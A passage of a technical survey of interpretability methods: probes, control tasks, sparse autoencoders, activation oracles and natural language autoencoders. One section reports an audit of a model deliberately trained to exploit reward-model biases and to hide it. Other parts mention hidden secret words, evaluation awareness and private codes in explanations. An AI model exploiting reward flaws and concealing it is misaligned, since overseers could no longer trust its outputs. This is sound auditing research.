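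Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task itself. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorization. The control task also removes ambiguity by giving each word a single random tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

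Their alternative, a control function, degrades the activation instead of the labels. For example, it can replace a word's vector, which depends on the sentence, with a fixed vector for that word. The information lost is

gain = I(X; Y) − I(c(X); Y),

where c(X) is the degraded activation. They measured this for multilingual BERT, another 2018 language model, in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of it and fixed vectors from a system called fastText left 0.39, so the sentence context in BERT's vectors contributed only 0.16 bits.

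BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in most of the others the estimated gain was negative. A true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector for a word in a sentence also identifies the word. With limited data, the probes had not learned to extract from BERT everything that fastText provided directly. So even these estimates, from the strongest probes Pimentel and colleagues could train, partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

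Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that, under their theory, if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A perfect probe would then measure a property of English and reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's activations do differ in this way, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar result for transformers that read from left to right. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on defining ease of extraction, but did not attempt a definition.

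### Counting the cost of the probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that includes the effort a probe requires. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the message length must also account for the probe.

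One way to do this is the online code. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label, from the probe trained on earlier blocks).

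Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels. If ten examples are enough to train a probe that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the message takes 10 + 90 × 0.152 ≈ 24 bits. If the probe needs 50 examples to reach that probability, the message takes about 58 bits. The two probes are equally accurate after training, but the label is easier to learn from the activations in the first case.

The other method, the variational code, encodes the probe's weights as well as the labels. Its length is the divergence between the distribution of weights after training and one agreed on beforehand, plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. Needing many precisely set weights makes the code longer.

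Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe correctly predicted 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones. With the variational code, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, and the online code gave a similar ratio. On ELMo's input vectors, which don't depend on context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter code, 163 kilobits against 267. Across ten probe settings, code lengths stayed stable but accuracies varied.

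### What usable information does to the dispute

Xu and colleagues defined usable information relative to a stated class of decoders, V, and much of the disagreement is about which V to choose. Pimentel and colleagues allow every decoder, so their argument concerns Shannon information. A linear probe limits V to linear decoders, so its score measures a different quantity rather than poorly estimating Shannon information. The right class depends on the question. Researchers should try the strongest decoder available if they want to know whether someone with stolen activations could recover a secret from them. To find out whether an attention head could pick the secret up, they should use a linear decoder, because attention heads read the residual stream through matrices.

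The other two measures are still useful alongside usable information. Usable information is defined by the best decoder in V, and unlike description length, it doesn't include how many examples it takes to find that decoder. It also doesn't separate structure from memorized words. ELMo's vectors identify words, so they contain usable information even about random tags, which is why a linear probe got 71.2% of them right. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can be negative for a single example, which means the decoder would have done better to ignore the input.

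*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity gave the wrong answer. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself for the label, was right on 74.48% of random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a separate test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that a representation may contain the information needed to predict labels even when they are random. High accuracy on a control task can therefore come partly from the representation.

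*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that the two kinds of control in dispute, randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations, are equivalent in theory and in experiments, and that either is better than relying on the probe's raw loss. Neither would reveal the problem Klein found, in which a probe for one opinion also responds to another, since the activations contain both opinions.

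### A test with known hidden states

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target, but the network may not have learned that encoding. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* with data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. His models had four states and six symbols. One of the states produces its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy regime, 45% in the medium regime and 24% in the hard regime. The probabilities of moving between states are the same in all three.

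Someone who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state; this set of probabilities is called a belief. Suppose the four states are equally likely and the next symbol is the most common one for the first state. The probability of the first state then rises from 25% to 83% in the easy regime, but only to 35% in the hard regime. The belief then changes again to allow for a possible move to another state. Because the experimenter knows the probabilities of all symbols and moves between states, they can calculate the correct belief exactly at every step.

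Abdullah X trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol until their loss was within 0.02 nats of the best possible. He then used ridge regression to recover the correct belief from the activations. The table gives the R² for the trained networks and the average divergence between the recovered and correct beliefs (lower is better) for three inputs to the regression.

| Regime | R², trained | Divergence, trained | Divergence, untrained | Divergence, last four symbols |
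|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The divergences are smallest in the hard regime, even though R² is lowest there, because beliefs vary so little that even a constant guess would be close.

An R² of 0.925 is weak evidence that a transformer has learned to track hidden states, because the trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones with the same architecture, and a regression on the last four symbols did as well or better. A likely explanation is that the belief depends mostly on recent symbols, which even an untrained transformer mixes into its activations, and a regression can recover them from there. The trained networks had learned something, since their predictions were nearly optimal, but the probe's score did not reflect it.

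Another measure did detect learning in the medium regime. Abdullah X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another. The divergence from the true transition probabilities was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones. In the easy regime the difference (0.114 and 0.120) was too small to be reliable, and in the hard regime the trained networks did no better than random states. The last four symbols, which had done well with the regression, gave a divergence of 0.964 in the medium regime. Clustering depends on which activations lie close together, while a regression can recover a belief from directions that contribute little to those distances. However, the networks were tiny, there were five runs per regime, and the clustering algorithm was given the true number of states.

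### Counts that the input does not give away

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a more convincing readout. In one of its tasks, a transformer reads a sequence made up of a, b and their inverses, and tracks three numbers. The number x is the count of a's minus the count of inverse a's, and y is the same for b. The number z depends on order, because each b adds the current x to z and each inverse b subtracts it. The sequences aab, aba and baa all end with x = 2 and y = 1, but their z values are 2, 1 and 0, so a model can't predict z from the final x and y alone. The trained models predicted all three numbers correctly about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100.

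Zhang and Li fitted a ridge regression to predict the number of preceding a's from first-layer activations at position 64. On new sequences where the current symbol was b, the prediction was off by 0.09 on average and always correct after rounding. They compared this result with three controls.

- **Embedding:** a probe on the current symbol's starting vector had an R² of about 0 and was right 9.6% of the time. The current symbol therefore does not give away the count.
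- **Shuffled labels:** a probe trained on activations paired with the wrong counts had an R² of −0.01 and was right 10.2% of the time.
- **Coordinates:** a regression on the true x, the true y and the current symbol had an R² of 0.67 and was right 19.6% of the time.

The coordinate control shows how well a probe can do using only a related quantity. If all four symbols are equally likely, x alone should explain exactly two thirds of the variance in the number of a's, which matches the result. A probe with an R² of 0.67 might therefore have found only x, but the probe on the activations had clearly found more.

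These controls don't include an untrained transformer, and the hidden Markov experiment suggests that this matters. An untrained attention layer roughly averages the vectors of earlier symbols, and at a fixed position the count can be calculated from the average, so an untrained network might do quite well here too. Averaging is a harder explanation to apply to Zhang and Li's next probe. They trained it to predict x from second-layer activations rescaled to the same length, fitting one set of weights to nine positions together. Its R² was above 0.99 at every tested position from 16 to 100, in all three models. Turning an average into a total requires multiplying by the position, which one linear probe can't do for every position. With shuffled labels, R² never exceeded 0.13. However, Zhang and Li note that the average count was also easy to read from the same layer, so the result does not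 identify a single code.

In another of their tasks, the probes failed to make the same distinction as the model. A transformer had to track permutations that fall into three classes of four. It identified the class 99.96% of the time but the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the four. Linear probes recovered the class from the transformer's hidden states but stayed near chance at identifying the permutation within the class.

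### From a linear probe to a linear representation

Researchers often take a successful linear probe as evidence that a network represents a property linearly. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) dispute this inference. Their argument has four steps.

1. With enough random nonlinear features of an input, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth property of that input.
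2. A linear probe can therefore succeed even if the property accounts for very little of the variation in the activations.
3. In a linear representation in the strong sense, which they call a linear world model, the property accounts for most of that variation.
4. So a successful linear probe does not establish a linear representation.

Kutluozen and colleagues support the opening premise with a theorem. To recover k properties with a squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

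d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

random features, where K bounds the size of the features and R (not the R² of a regression) measures how complicated the properties are in terms of them. Halving the error takes twice as many features. In a simulation with two hidden values, an untrained network about 100 units wide already gave an R² close to 1.

Real networks may be too narrow for this to be decisive. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a vision model with 768 numbers per vector, for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained one. Both figures used a fixed ridge penalty, which hurts the untrained model more because its features vary less, as in the example with s = 0.1. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained model's R² doubled to 0.66. Much of the apparent benefit of training therefore came from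 the fixed penalty, but a gap remained, especially for the animals. At this width, comparing a probe with a well-tuned untrained baseline is still informative.

A linear probe can recover properties perfectly even when they explain little of the activation's variance. Suppose an activation has 100 entries with equal variance, of which two store the properties of interest and 98 store unrelated things. A linear probe recovers both properties perfectly, but a regression predicting the activation from the properties explains only 2% of the variance. In the simulation, with networks 1,024 units wide, the probe's R² was 1.000 for every network. The R² of the reverse regression was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on its weights, 0.78 for one trained without, and about 0.2 for an untrained one.

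The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained version. Twelve positions cannot explain all the variation in the model's activations, so Kutluozen and colleagues also calculated the highest R² possible. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of that maximum and the untrained one 5%. They also trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained model therefore lies between a random feature map and a linear world model.

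The reverse measure can mislead too. On two standard image datasets, trained models had a higher ordinary R² than untrained ones but a lower reverse R², apparently because the untrained activations varied along only a few directions. A property also gets a low reverse R² if the network encodes it faithfully along a curve rather than a straight line.

The definition in step 3 is the most debatable part of the argument. A general-purpose network has to encode many properties, so a few of them will rarely account for most of the variation, and Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect them to. Many researchers use "linear representation" in a weaker sense, to mean that the property can be read along a fixed direction. A successful linear probe does show this for the inputs it was tested on. The comparison with an untrained network addresses the separate question of whether training created the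 direction.

Saurez and colleagues defend the weaker claim by appealing to the model's architecture. Attention heads and the unembedding read the residual stream through matrices. If such a matrix reads a property as w·h, the part of the activation h perpendicular to w has no effect, so the relevant part must lie along w in every context. This is correct for properties that the model reads in this way, but a successful probe does not show that the model reads the probed property in this way. An unembedding with linearly independent columns preserves every direction in its input, so any property that a linear probe can read perfectly also meets their definition of being decodable through the unembedding, even in an untrained network.

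### Sparse autoencoders as readouts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It learns by reconstructing unlabelled activations. Researchers hope that each direction will match one property, so that they could read the property from a single number. Like a layer of the network, an autoencoder can make information easier to use but can't add any.

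Autoencoders have had modest results as readouts. Saurez and colleagues found that autoencoders trained without class labels produced features aligned with the directions of words such as "France". But they cite a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks. In Abdullah X's experiment, clustering the autoencoder's output instead of the raw activations raised the divergence from 0.114 to 0.117 in the easy regime, 0.221 to 0.258 in the medium one, and 0.360 to 0.416 in the hard one. He tried only one configuration, trained for two passes over the data. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may be more useful for properties that are rarely active or contribute little variance, which their own measures tend to miss.

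## What do decoders that answer in words recover?

A probe returns only the label or number that researchers trained it to predict, so every new question needs a new probe. Since 2024 several groups have trained language models as decoders instead. Such a decoder takes activations from another model, the subject model, as part of its input and answers in ordinary sentences. Like a probe, it is trained, but it has billions of weights and contains a great deal of information about the world before it receives any activations.

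### Answering questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. To train a decoder for it, they needed activations whose contents someone could already describe. They used conversations in which a system prompt, an instruction at the start, tells the assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and a question about the assistant's tone, and learns to give the answer that the instruction implies. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

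L = −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier answer tokens, question, activations).

This is the loss used to train a logistic-regression probe, applied to each token of the answer in turn. Training changes only the decoder. Pan and colleagues report that the decoder beat competing probes at uncovering hidden system prompts and extracting relations between things.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used the same approach with about a million training examples of three kinds. Some came from Pan and colleagues. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the largest group, the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place where the activations came from. That task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

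The oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation, and after the second layer Karvonen and colleagues add the activation v to the placeholder's vector h:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of each activation but not its length, and cannot recover anything that the subject model encodes in the length alone.

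### Recovering a secret word

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. The Taboo task uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without stating it. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from prompts that asked for the secret and got harmless replies, then asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals, which was based on the logit lens.

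The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the secret word was not in the prompts. In another task, models followed a hidden instruction written in encoded form. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used model internals. But prompting the models to complete a sentence about their secret worked better than the oracle.

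Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle often guesses without expressing uncertainty. This makes an oracle that is wrong 79% of the time hard to use, because its wrong answers sound like its right ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, sampling several answers and keeping only the items where most of them agree. On the paper's version of Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the items where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items.

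Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on narrow tasks for which linear probes were available. The oracles could match the probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle's advantage is that people can ask it new questions without retraining it.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Question-answering decoders need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a round trip. One language model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and predicts the activation. Both start as copies of the subject model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The loss is the average of

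|h − reconstructor(z)|²,

with every activation rescaled to length 1. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the R² from earlier calculated over the whole vector.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the descriptions. The FVE after this stage is usually 0.3 to 0.4.
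2. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same texts by ordinary regression. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable English, and some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text while the FVE went up. In later runs, a penalty for moving too far from the starting verbalizer also helps keep the text readable.

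The round trip provides a check that the question-answering decoders lack. The reconstructor never receives the activation, so the FVE could not rise above 0 if the text carried no information about the activation. The developers also tested whether the texts help answer questions with known answers. On one set of classification tasks, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% during the second stage. They point out that a model given the original text would probably do well on such tasks too.

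### What the reconstruction check misses

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the text these autoencoders produce can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

The explanations often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which the source text says that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but gives the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations. They were still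 informative enough for a language model that saw only the explanation to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighboring tokens. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat with further training, though they had expected it to fall because deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

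Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, offers an explanation for why these decoders get details wrong. He replaced 1,517 specific claims in text generated by a released autoencoder with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse, so training would hardly have penalized most of these errors. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Dingeto's probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic, which suggests that many details were missing from the activations.

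The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Suppose a verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor learns to turn "mirror" into the activation for a lamp. The reconstruction is then perfect even though the text is wrong. Dingeto found private codes like this in all five of his standard runs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew every fact.

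Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of codes. But paraphrasing "mirror" preserves its meaning, so these tests can miss a code made of false statements. Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. The share of coded claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

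The check can also fail to reward a true statement. Because the activation h and the prediction u both have length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2h·u. If μ is the average of all the activations that a text could describe, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2|μ|.

Lek and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The text "horizontal" rules out two of them, but right and left still average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the text earns no reward, even though it is true and informative. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise, a task in which knowing that the activation is horizontal helps. In their experiments, the method kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of confabulation, though it still does not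 reward truth directly.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a direct reward for claims that a language model could verify from the source text. The reward made the explanations substantially more accurate when it was used for the last 50 training steps, but vague when it was used throughout training. This method also cannot check claims about the subject model's unspoken reasoning, which people most want these explanations to describe.

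### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

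An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. A run succeeded if the agent's report established that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that could only talk to the model and use the autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

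The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. The autoencoder did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they found the invented study almost immediately. It mainly helped agents connect a behavior with its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they discovered.

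These results are less clear evidence about activations than they seem, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model. The invented study was not in the autoencoder's own training data, but the verbalizer's weights already contained information about it, so detecting a chocolate recipe might have been enough to produce a mention of the study. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but not reward models, so the results do seem to depend on what the activations contain.

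### Reading the model or reading its input

With all these decoders, a correct answer may reflect the decoder's own knowledge rather than something the subject model computed. Suppose the subject model reads a sentence about Japan, and a decoder given its activations correctly says that the currency is the yen. The subject model may have computed "yen", or the decoder may have recovered the word "Japan" and supplied the currency itself. The inversion experiments showed that activations preserve the input text almost perfectly, so the second explanation is always possible in principle.

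In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions contain information that someone can get only by inspecting the model's internal states. They took questions from earlier evaluations, such as those about currencies, and gave an ordinary Llama model the input text instead of the activations. It answered 64% correctly, the same as a decoder trained with Pan and colleagues' method to read the activations. With a Ministral model, accuracy was 68% from the text and 61% from the activations.

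They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of one layer, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for the decoder, and 76% on athletes' sports, compared with 84% for the decoder. Reconstructing the text and reasoning from it could therefore explain much of the decoder's success, although these results do not prove that the decoder worked that way.

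Their last experiment used facts that only the subject model had learned. They invented people with favorite foods, sports and board games, and trained the subject model on their biographies. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names. In the second, they shuffled the facts, and in the third, both names and facts were fantasy. The trained decoder named the favorite board game 42% of the time in the first version, 1% in the second and never in the third. In the second version, the decoder's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the shuffled facts.

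The activations did contain some information about the facts. On a larger fantasy dataset, a linear probe was right 25% of the time, against 10% for guessing, while the decoders scored zero. The probe had an easier task, because it chose from at most ten labels while the decoders had to produce the name. But Li and colleagues had also trained one decoder on the fantasy biographies, so that it had learned the names and facts, and it still scored zero, so a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain its failure.

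### Problems that the subject model gets wrong

If the subject model makes a mistake, a decoder that reads its reasoning should report the mistake, while one that solves the problem itself may report the right answer. In 2026 researchers tested this with competition mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When an oracle for Qwen3-8B received activations from the text of a problem, it could write a fluent solution that led to the right answer, and it seemed to do so just as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong.

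Natural language autoencoders did somewhat better on the same problems. Among the 123 easiest, explanations for Gemma-3-27B mentioned the model's answer 84% of the time when the answer was right and 47% when it was wrong, but they never identified a wrong answer as the likely one. The explanations came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so Gemma may not yet have computed its final answer at that point.

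The same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent explanations from the problem statements alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten invented explanations as from a real one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation across the problems was closer to the true activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was. A low reconstruction error therefore did not guarantee that an explanation described the model's own calculation.

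### The developers' replies

Anthropic, which helped develop the oracles, acknowledges this problem. Its summary of the work gives a hypothetical example in which a model's activations represent several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer this from those facts and wrongly attribute the conclusion to the model.

The developers' best evidence against the objection comes from fine-tuned models such as Taboo, since an oracle trained on the original model cannot have learned what fine-tuning added. Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt Li and colleagues' test with 100 invented people and shuffled facts. Open-weight oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but text reconstruction does not explain them, because the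 prompts contained only a name.

However, such models may be unusually easy to read. Fine-tuning for one narrow behavior can leave a strong trace in the activations, and the Taboo models' training data included 90% ordinary chat to reduce this. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) therefore tried more ordinary tasks in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. In one, the oracle had to detect whether a user's stated preference had changed a model's answer, using activations from the whole response. The oracle's AUC was 0.60, while a probe reached 0.77, though the probe was tested on its own training data.

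Bauer and colleagues reply that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question, so their answers hide information that is present in the underlying scores. On their test of this behavior, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. A tendency to say "no" should not lower an AUC calculated from those scores, so it may not fully explain the earlier result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their verbalizers have less to guess from than an oracle, because they receive one activation and no question. They also edited explanations to test whether this changed the model's behavior. One explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The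 model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the explanation of the planned rhyme, but the edit itself contained the new words.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read a few explanations of its activations than when it read the text itself. Explanations that only copied the text could not produce this improvement. But the verbalizer that wrote them might still have reconstructed the text and drawn its own conclusions from it, since its training rewards it for describing texts in detail.

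### Controls for the two explanations

One control keeps the tokens the same and changes the model's state. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, then inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning. The oracle received activations from those phrases and had to determine whether information was missing. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing fact. Bauer and colleagues included a similar test in their benchmark and report a significant improvement with their new training data. The questions in that data are about what a model will write next and are meant to be hard to answer from the text so far.

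Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the state in another way when they studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. After they made the test prompts more realistic, the verbalizer's explanations mentioned such suspicions less often, or no more often. A decoder that only reconstructed the prompts could produce the same result. Prompt reconstruction has more difficulty explaining why the suspicions became more common on all six evaluations when they added a direction for "being tested" to the activations, and less common when they subtracted it. This shows that the verbalizer responds to the activations, though it may have been reading the added direction rather than a belief.

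A stricter control tests whether the decoder helps someone who already has the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who include developers of both methods, asked an agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent predicted no better with oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoder's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but said that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behavior.

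The most direct comparison would be to train two copies of the same decoder on the same questions, giving one the activations and the other the text that produced them. Bauer and colleagues briefly tried this and found similar performance, but they do not consider the result strong evidence. Even if the result holds up, an oracle could still show which activation contains a piece of information, but it would not help someone monitoring a model whose text they can already read.

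## Can activations be written as a structure of symbols?

A probe or a language-model decoder can recover one fact from an activation without showing how the rest of the vector is put together. Symbolic methods begin with a proposed formula for the activation. If the input is a sentence or a list, the formula has to account for both the elements and their order.

### The binding problem

The simplest formula adds up one vector for each word. Suppose "cats" has the vector (2, 1), "dogs" has (1, 3) and "chase" has (0, 2). The sentence "cats chase dogs" then has the vector (3, 6), and so does "dogs chase cats", because the order of a sum doesn't matter. No decoder could tell from (3, 6) which animals are chasing. How a network connects an element with its position is what cognitive scientists, usually discussing the brain, call the binding problem.

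One solution is to give every combination of word and grammatical position its own vector, so "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have different vectors. Adding vectors then preserves the structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are unlikely to do this because they would need too many vectors. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, they would need a million. The vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would also have nothing in common, although both are about cats.

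### Tensor product representations

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which build each combination of an element and a position from two reusable vectors. Each element, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r. The sum of the tables for all filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

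For example, let the subject have the role vector (1, 0) and the object (0.6, 0.8), the same two directions as in the earlier toy network. Leaving out the verb, which would need a third role, the code for "cats chase dogs" is

(2, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, 3) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8).

The first table has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the second has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.8, 2.4). Their sum has the rows (2.6, 0.8) and (2.8, 2.4). The sum for "dogs chase cats" has the rows (2.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 0.8), so the two sentences now have different codes.

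Retrieving a filler from the table is called unbinding, and is done by taking the dot product of each row with a suitable vector. The obvious choice for the subject is its own role vector, (1, 0), which returns (2.6, 2.8). This is the vector for "cats" plus 0.6 times the vector for "dogs", because the two role vectors have a dot product of 0.6. The word vector closest to (2.6, 2.8) is the one for "dogs", so unbinding with the role vector retrieves the wrong word.

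The vector (1, −0.75), which supplied the linear probe's weights in the toy network, is orthogonal to the object's role. Unbinding with it returns (2, 1), which is exactly the vector for "cats". To recover the object, unbinding with (0, 1.25) returns (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". Unbinding is the same operation as the probe's, applied to whole word vectors instead of single numbers.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that exact unbinding is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A third role in the two-dimensional example would break this condition. Unbinding can still work then if the leak is small enough that the result stays closer to the right filler than to any other.

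An activation is a single list of numbers rather than a table, and the network's design fixes its length. McCoy and colleagues therefore use the formula

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The matrix W turns the summed table, written out as one long vector, into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector. W can also rotate and stretch that vector, which is necessary because a network need not store the table's entries in any particular order.

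Even with this freedom, the formula makes predictions that a network could easily violate. Write [QMZ] for the activation produced by the list Q, M, Z, and suppose that the roles are first, second and third. Then

[QMZ] − [QS] + [VS] = [VMZ],

because the contributions of "Q first" and "S second" cancel. Nothing in the design of an ordinary neural network forces its activations to obey this equation.

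### Fitting the formula to a network

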